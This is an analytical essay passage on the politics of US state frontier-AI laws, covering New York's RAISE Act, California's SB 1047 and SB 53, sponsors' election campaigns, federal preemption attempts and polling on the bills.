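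Hochul also kept control of the terms by issuing her order without waiting to negotiate over the legislature's bill. That bill, passed in June, included its own one-year pause and would require data center developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources. Her office said she wanted to act quickly and might still sign it. In early September the bill was still awaiting her decision, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

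On both this bill and the RAISE Act, the legislature acted first and Hochul replied with her own text. Her text on data centers gave the industry's opponents the main thing they had asked for, at least for a year, while her text on frontier models removed most of what was distinctive in the RAISE Act. She may just prefer to write the rules herself, whether they favor the industry or its opponents.

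Lewis notes that in 2026 Hochul also signed limits on the AI chatbot features that companies can offer to children. Like Newsom, she was more willing to restrict AI products whose harm parents could see than to let the state decide whether a powerful new model was safe to release.

The wider records suggest that both governors were cautious about new burdens on business unless the harm was easy to explain to voters, not that either favored the tech industry across the board. Frontier AI bills did badly under that approach in 2024 and 2025 because the harms they were meant to prevent had mostly not happened yet. Industry lobbyists could benefit from the governors' caution without having created it.

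### Bores loses to another supporter of the RAISE Act

Bores lost the primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote to about 35 percent for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came a distant third.

Both sides of the fight over AI regulation spent heavily on one House primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, more than 25 times what the American Innovators Network had reportedly spent on fighting AI regulation in the state the year before. Groups that favor stricter AI rules spent even more to help him, $19 million according to Rogelberg. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million for one network, Public First. The figures are compatible because other donors also supported Bores, including Chris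 Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic and pledged about $3.5 million.

Reporters often called the race a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, which oversimplified the funding on both sides. Leading the Future's money came from Brockman and investors, among others. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First, told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. The label still hurt Bores, because support from one AI company made it harder for him to run as the man the AI companies feared. Schlossberg told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other rivals said much the same.

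Bores lost, although outside spending was nearly even, with $19 million for him and about $18 million against him. The money against him combines Leading the Future's spending with the $10 million that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put behind Lasher. Counting only AI money, Bores had more than twice as much outside help as opposition.

Voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the RAISE Act, so the result does not show what they thought of it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the bill and supported a moratorium on data centers. Before the vote, Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." On election night, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

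The two men differed in other ways. Lasher was expected to win and had the support of Bloomberg, Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the congressman retiring from the seat. Bores's opponents had plenty of time to raise his past work for the data company Palantir, which he said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Voters also ranked AI low among the issues that mattered most to them.

Hochul endorsed Lasher over Bores in the primary, six months after Bores had raised $250,000 for her campaign and accepted a much weaker version of his bill. Sponsors who reach a deal with a governor on one law evidently can't count on the governor's help with other things.

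The attack ads may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin works for a group that backs frontier AI bills, so he had reason to want the ads to look like a mistake. Bores could also have risen in the polls through ordinary campaigning and the $19 million spent in his support. Still, it is plausible that Bores, previously one of 150 Assembly members, became famous because the industry's best-funded super PAC attacked him.

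It is hard to say what other legislators learned from the Manhattan race. A legislator considering a strong AI bill could reasonably conclude that sponsoring it might bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and that other groups would probably pay to answer them. In Utah the same week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressured him to drop, won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs. His win doesn't cancel out the Manhattan loss, but it shows that sponsoring an AI bill doesn't always end in defeat.

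### Wiener wins Pelosi's seat

Wiener did better. In November 2026 he defeated Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, for the San Francisco House seat that Pelosi was giving up. Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent with about 57 percent of the votes counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). CBS News projected his win in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

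Pelosi, whose criticism of SB 1047 had given Newsom cover for his veto, endorsed Chan. She could not stop Wiener from winning her seat.

AI safety money also supported Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Public First Action put another $3 million behind him a month before the vote. *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) cites campaign filings that show at least $18 million in spending to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. Some of the money behind Wiener might not have been spent if he had not carried SB 1047 and SB 53, so the bills may have helped him even with voters who had never heard of them.

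Wiener would have been a strong candidate even without either bill. Zhou and Gilman credit his experience, his money and his head start. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years and was at least as well known for his work on housing as for the bills. After Chan conceded, Wiener talked about housing, health care and transit.

Wiener carried two frontier AI bills and won by a comfortable margin in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many voters work in tech. His victory counts against the prediction that sponsoring such bills would ruin a politician's career, since San Francisco should have been among the most likely places for that to happen.

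Comparing the two races does not isolate the effect of the bills either. Bores and Wiener differed in experience, opponents, endorsements and money, and they ran in different kinds of election, one a crowded primary and the other a contest between two finalists. A real test would compare two similar candidates in similar districts, only one of whom had sponsored an AI bill, but no such comparison is available.

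Neither governor knew how the sponsors' campaigns would end when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul agreed to her terms that December. The campaigns could therefore have influenced them only through what they expected to happen. By December, Bores was a candidate whose bill a rich super PAC had singled out, and Hochul had to guess whether that made it more dangerous to disappoint him or to help him.

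## Federal threats, California's law and public opinion

While the sponsors bargained with their governors, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws (preemption). If the Republicans had succeeded, much of what the sponsors won could have become unenforceable. Even the failed attempts may have affected what the governors were willing to sign.

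### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation. Wiener expanded SB 53 soon afterwards, on 8 July. The vote may explain his timing, but the experts' report in June explains it at least as well.

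MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported in September that a moratorium was "back in play" in Congress as SB 53 reached Newsom's desk. In November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt failed too, and Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her redline and eight days before she signed the RAISE Act.

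An executive order can't repeal a state law. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text, instead gives instructions to federal officials:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
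- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a national law that preempts state laws.

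The order named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. But its instruction to the FCC clearly threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist mostly of reporting and disclosure duties. The order also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information.

The White House's draft law was not meant to preempt state laws on child safety or most state rules on data centers. Hochul was bolder on both subjects in 2026, but both were also popular with voters, so the exemptions may not have influenced her.

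### Caution or defiance

The federal threat could have made Hochul more cautious. She knew it was coming, since she had talked about federal interference the day before she sent the redline. Copying California would make it harder for the White House to complain about a patchwork of conflicting state laws, and would give New York a larger state as an ally in any legal fight. But there is no public evidence that her staff gave this as a reason.

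The threat also gave Democrats a reason to sign. Berman and Oberfield called Hochul's signature an apparent "act of defiance" toward Trump, and her office had already cited the "absence of federal leadership" to justify state action. Newsom had likewise used the moratorium to justify state action when he praised his experts' report in June 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that when he signed SB 53, he said California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

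The timing slightly favors the second explanation. Hochul moved toward the sponsors after Trump signed the order. If it had frightened her, she would more likely have stuck to her first offer or vetoed the bill. But signing a copy of SB 53 would also have defied Trump, so his order helps explain why she signed a bill at all but does little to explain why she agreed to a 72-hour reporting deadline or a new office.

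It's harder to see much effect on Newsom. When he signed SB 53, the Senate had already rejected one moratorium almost unanimously and Trump had not yet issued his order. Newsom could sign without much fear of federal retaliation, but he also had less to gain from defying the federal government.

### Preemption at the end of 2026

The order has not stopped either frontier law. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. In February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the commerce secretary about Colorado's law and the RAISE Act, warning of a "growing patchwork" (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026)). The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list and still had not published it in late June, according to WLF. The FCC's deadline could not start until the list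 was published.

The task force had more success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court then barred the state from enforcing the law. In May the governor signed a milder replacement, before any court had decided whether the original was legal. A lawsuit can therefore push a state to weaken a law without a final ruling, but Colorado's law dealt with discrimination and covered many more businesses than SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

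In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress does have the power to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two lawmakers followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar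 states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets.

The FRONTIER Act would also restore much of what Wiener, Bores and Gounardes had lost. Large developers would need an annual independent audit and would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. The commerce secretary could temporarily stop a company from releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A sponsor who cared only about how strictly the country regulates frontier models might reasonably trade a state law for this one, depending on how willing federal officials were to use their powers.

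On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the agenda. By its count, Democrats had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a new law will probably need Trump's signature. By the end of November, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and both states' laws still stood.

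### How SB 53 changed the bargaining in New York

States often copy one another's laws, but a New York copy of SB 53 would have added little beyond enforcement by the state's attorney general. Lapowsky contrasts this with copying a privacy law, which gives a state's residents new rights, whereas SB 53 applies to the companies themselves.

On the line from 0 to 10 used earlier to illustrate veto bargaining, 0 is no law, 10 is the sponsor's ideal and 4 is the governor's. SB 53 can also be placed at about 4, since Hochul proposed copying it. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the failure of the RAISE Act would have left New York at 0. Afterwards, it would have left the state at about 4, because the biggest developers had to obey California's law anyway.

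| | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Result if New York passes nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Sponsors' gain from accepting a law at 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongest law the governor will sign | 8 | 4 |
| Strongest law she will sign if the credit is worth one point to her | 9 | 5 |

Once SB 53 was law, the sponsors had almost nothing to lose by refusing a copy of it, so "take it or leave it" was a much weaker threat. But SB 53 also made Hochul's veto threat more believable. Before it, she would have preferred a bill at 7 to no law at all, but now she could veto that bill and still have roughly the policy she wanted.

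If both sides cared only about policy, they would not have made a deal, because no alternative to 4 was better for both of them. But suppose that the credit for signing a popular bill, or avoiding the blame for a veto, was worth one point to Hochul. She would then sign anything up to 5, while the sponsors would accept anything above 4. The law would end up between 4 and 5, which fairly describes California's text with faster reporting, a new office and higher fines for repeat violations.

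This reasoning has several weaknesses. The sponsors wanted credit too, especially Bores. If passing any law was worth a point to them, they would have accepted a copy of SB 53, and Hochul would not have needed to add anything. Hochul's ideal of 4 is also only a guess. She may have copied SB 53 because it was available and easy to defend, and if she privately wanted 5, she conceded nothing by agreeing to it.

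SB 53 also had weaknesses as a fallback. It did not take effect until January 2026, and Trump's order raised the possibility of a lawsuit against it. WLF points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, so a New York copy might have survived for a while if a court blocked California's version. The copy would not have helped if Congress had preempted both laws.

### Why companies came to prefer California's law

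OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress should handle the issue. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one. By the same argument, he said, California "never would have passed its data privacy law", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

Axios reported that by December 2025, AI companies and startups were asking New York to follow California more closely. The obvious reason is that SB 53 had dropped most of what they had fought in SB 1047. A matching New York law would also cost the largest developers little. Some people had already proposed SB 53 as a national standard, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

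But there is also a good argument for common rules, even strict ones. Developers usually train one model and release it across the country. If every state defined a frontier model or a safety incident differently, a company would have to check each model and each event against every definition. That would take up safety staff's time and might not make anyone safer.

A strict state can also end up making decisions for people who did not elect its legislature. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy make this argument for Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund the campaign against Bores. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they say that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state can burden interstate trade. In their view, Congress's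 failure to act does not entitle states to pass sweeping laws.

This argument is strongest against the RAISE Act's original release ban. If a New York court had blocked a model, the developer might have delayed its release everywhere during the appeal. The argument is weaker against disclosure rules, since a company can publish one safety plan online for readers in every state. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents doesn't create a conflict either, because a company that reports to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

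Trump's order said that a patchwork of laws is particularly hard on startups. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, but both frontier laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York avoided much of the problem by using California's definitions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that developers were not yet facing the heavy extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Carnegie was not disinterested, since its president had co-led Newsom's expert group, but the overlap between the two texts supports its conclusion and part of Hochul's case for starting from SB 53.

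However, states that want a common rule must still decide how strict to make it. California could have matched New York's reporting deadline instead. Illinois went further than both states in 2026 by requiring outside evaluation, which Wiener had been unable to keep in SB 53 and the New York sponsors had dropped from their bill. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state policy at Anthropic, called the Illinois law "the strongest AI safety bill", according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

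*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest state proposals failed while milder ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. The same happened with other kinds of AI bills. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes state lawmakers returning with more targeted proposals after governors vetoed or derailed broad ones. Wiener's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 was therefore fairly typical.

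### What the polls found

Groups on both sides of the fight over SB 1047 used polls. Supporters often cited a David Binder Research survey that found strong support for the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors stricter AI rules, published several surveys, including *New Poll* in July 2024 and *Poll* in August. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports a national survey that a group backing the bill paid for. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll with the opposite result, described in *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024).

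| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 2024 | Likely voters in California | 77% supported SB 1047, rising to 82% after they heard more about it |
| AIPI, July 2024 | California voters | 59% supported it and 20% opposed it |
| AIPI, August 2024 | 1,000 California voters, online | 65% supported it and 25% opposed it |
| Poll promoted by the Chamber, August 2024 | Likely voters in California | 28% supported it and 46% opposed it |
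| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | Registered voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign it |

Differences in wording explain much of the disagreement between the polls. AIPI's July poll gave both sides' arguments, telling people that supporters feared the use of powerful models for cyberattacks, while opponents accused supporters of fearmongering and warned of needless red tape (AIPI (2024)). The poll promoted by the Chamber told people that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies and jobs out of California, then asked whether they supported the bill.

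AIPI also wrote poll questions with an economist who opposed SB 1047, so that both sides could accept them. More than six in ten voters supported the bill, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. This is probably the best evidence that most Californians liked the idea.

They may not have felt strongly about it, though. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent wanted their state representatives to vote for SB 1047 and 15 percent against it, but 38 percent were unsure (AIPI (2024)). Many respondents probably learned what the bill did from the question itself.

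The poll promoted by the Chamber also found that 51 percent thought the federal government was the best place to address AI safety, while 25 percent preferred the states. This partly supports the industry's case for national rules. But the question did not cover what states should do if Congress failed to act, the situation Newsom and Hochul faced.

Pollsters gave SB 53 less attention. The advocacy group TechEquity found that 70 percent of Californians supported strong AI laws, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but its question was about AI laws in general. People who want strong laws might have thought SB 53 too weak.

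In New York, Empire Report's *NEW POLL* reported that 84 percent of voters supported the RAISE Act, including 97 percent of Black voters, 90 percent of white voters and 79 percent of Hispanic voters. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with roughly New York's usual mix of voters, overall support would be well above 84 percent unless everyone else was much less supportive. The article also urges legislators to act on the results, so it is best read as advocacy. Even if it overstates support by 20 points, 64 percent of voters would still have favored the bill.

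### Whether public opinion constrained the governors

Public support did not stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047. He could not run for governor again, and most voters were unlikely to choose a presidential candidate because of one technical bill. The national poll may have been meant to remind him that Democrats outside California might vote for him if he ran for president.

Hochul had more reason to worry because she faced an election in 2026. In the New York poll, 64 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, and 4 percent said less likely. Such answers usually exaggerate how much an issue matters, since people are thinking about it only because a pollster just asked. Even in Bores's expensive primary, voters ranked AI low among their concerns.

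Polls could still have made a veto less attractive to Hochul. But they gave her little reason to accept the sponsors' version over her own, because voters who liked the idea of safety rules for AI companies would probably have been satisfied with a copy of SB 53. Few voters would have noticed whether companies had 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. Public opinion therefore probably helped the sponsors more in getting a signature than in negotiating the text.

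Wiener's choices in 2024 suggest that sponsors also didn't let polls decide the details of their bills. AIPI asked Californians that August about the changes Anthropic wanted in SB 1047 and reported that most respondents disagreed with them. Wiener accepted many of the changes the same month.
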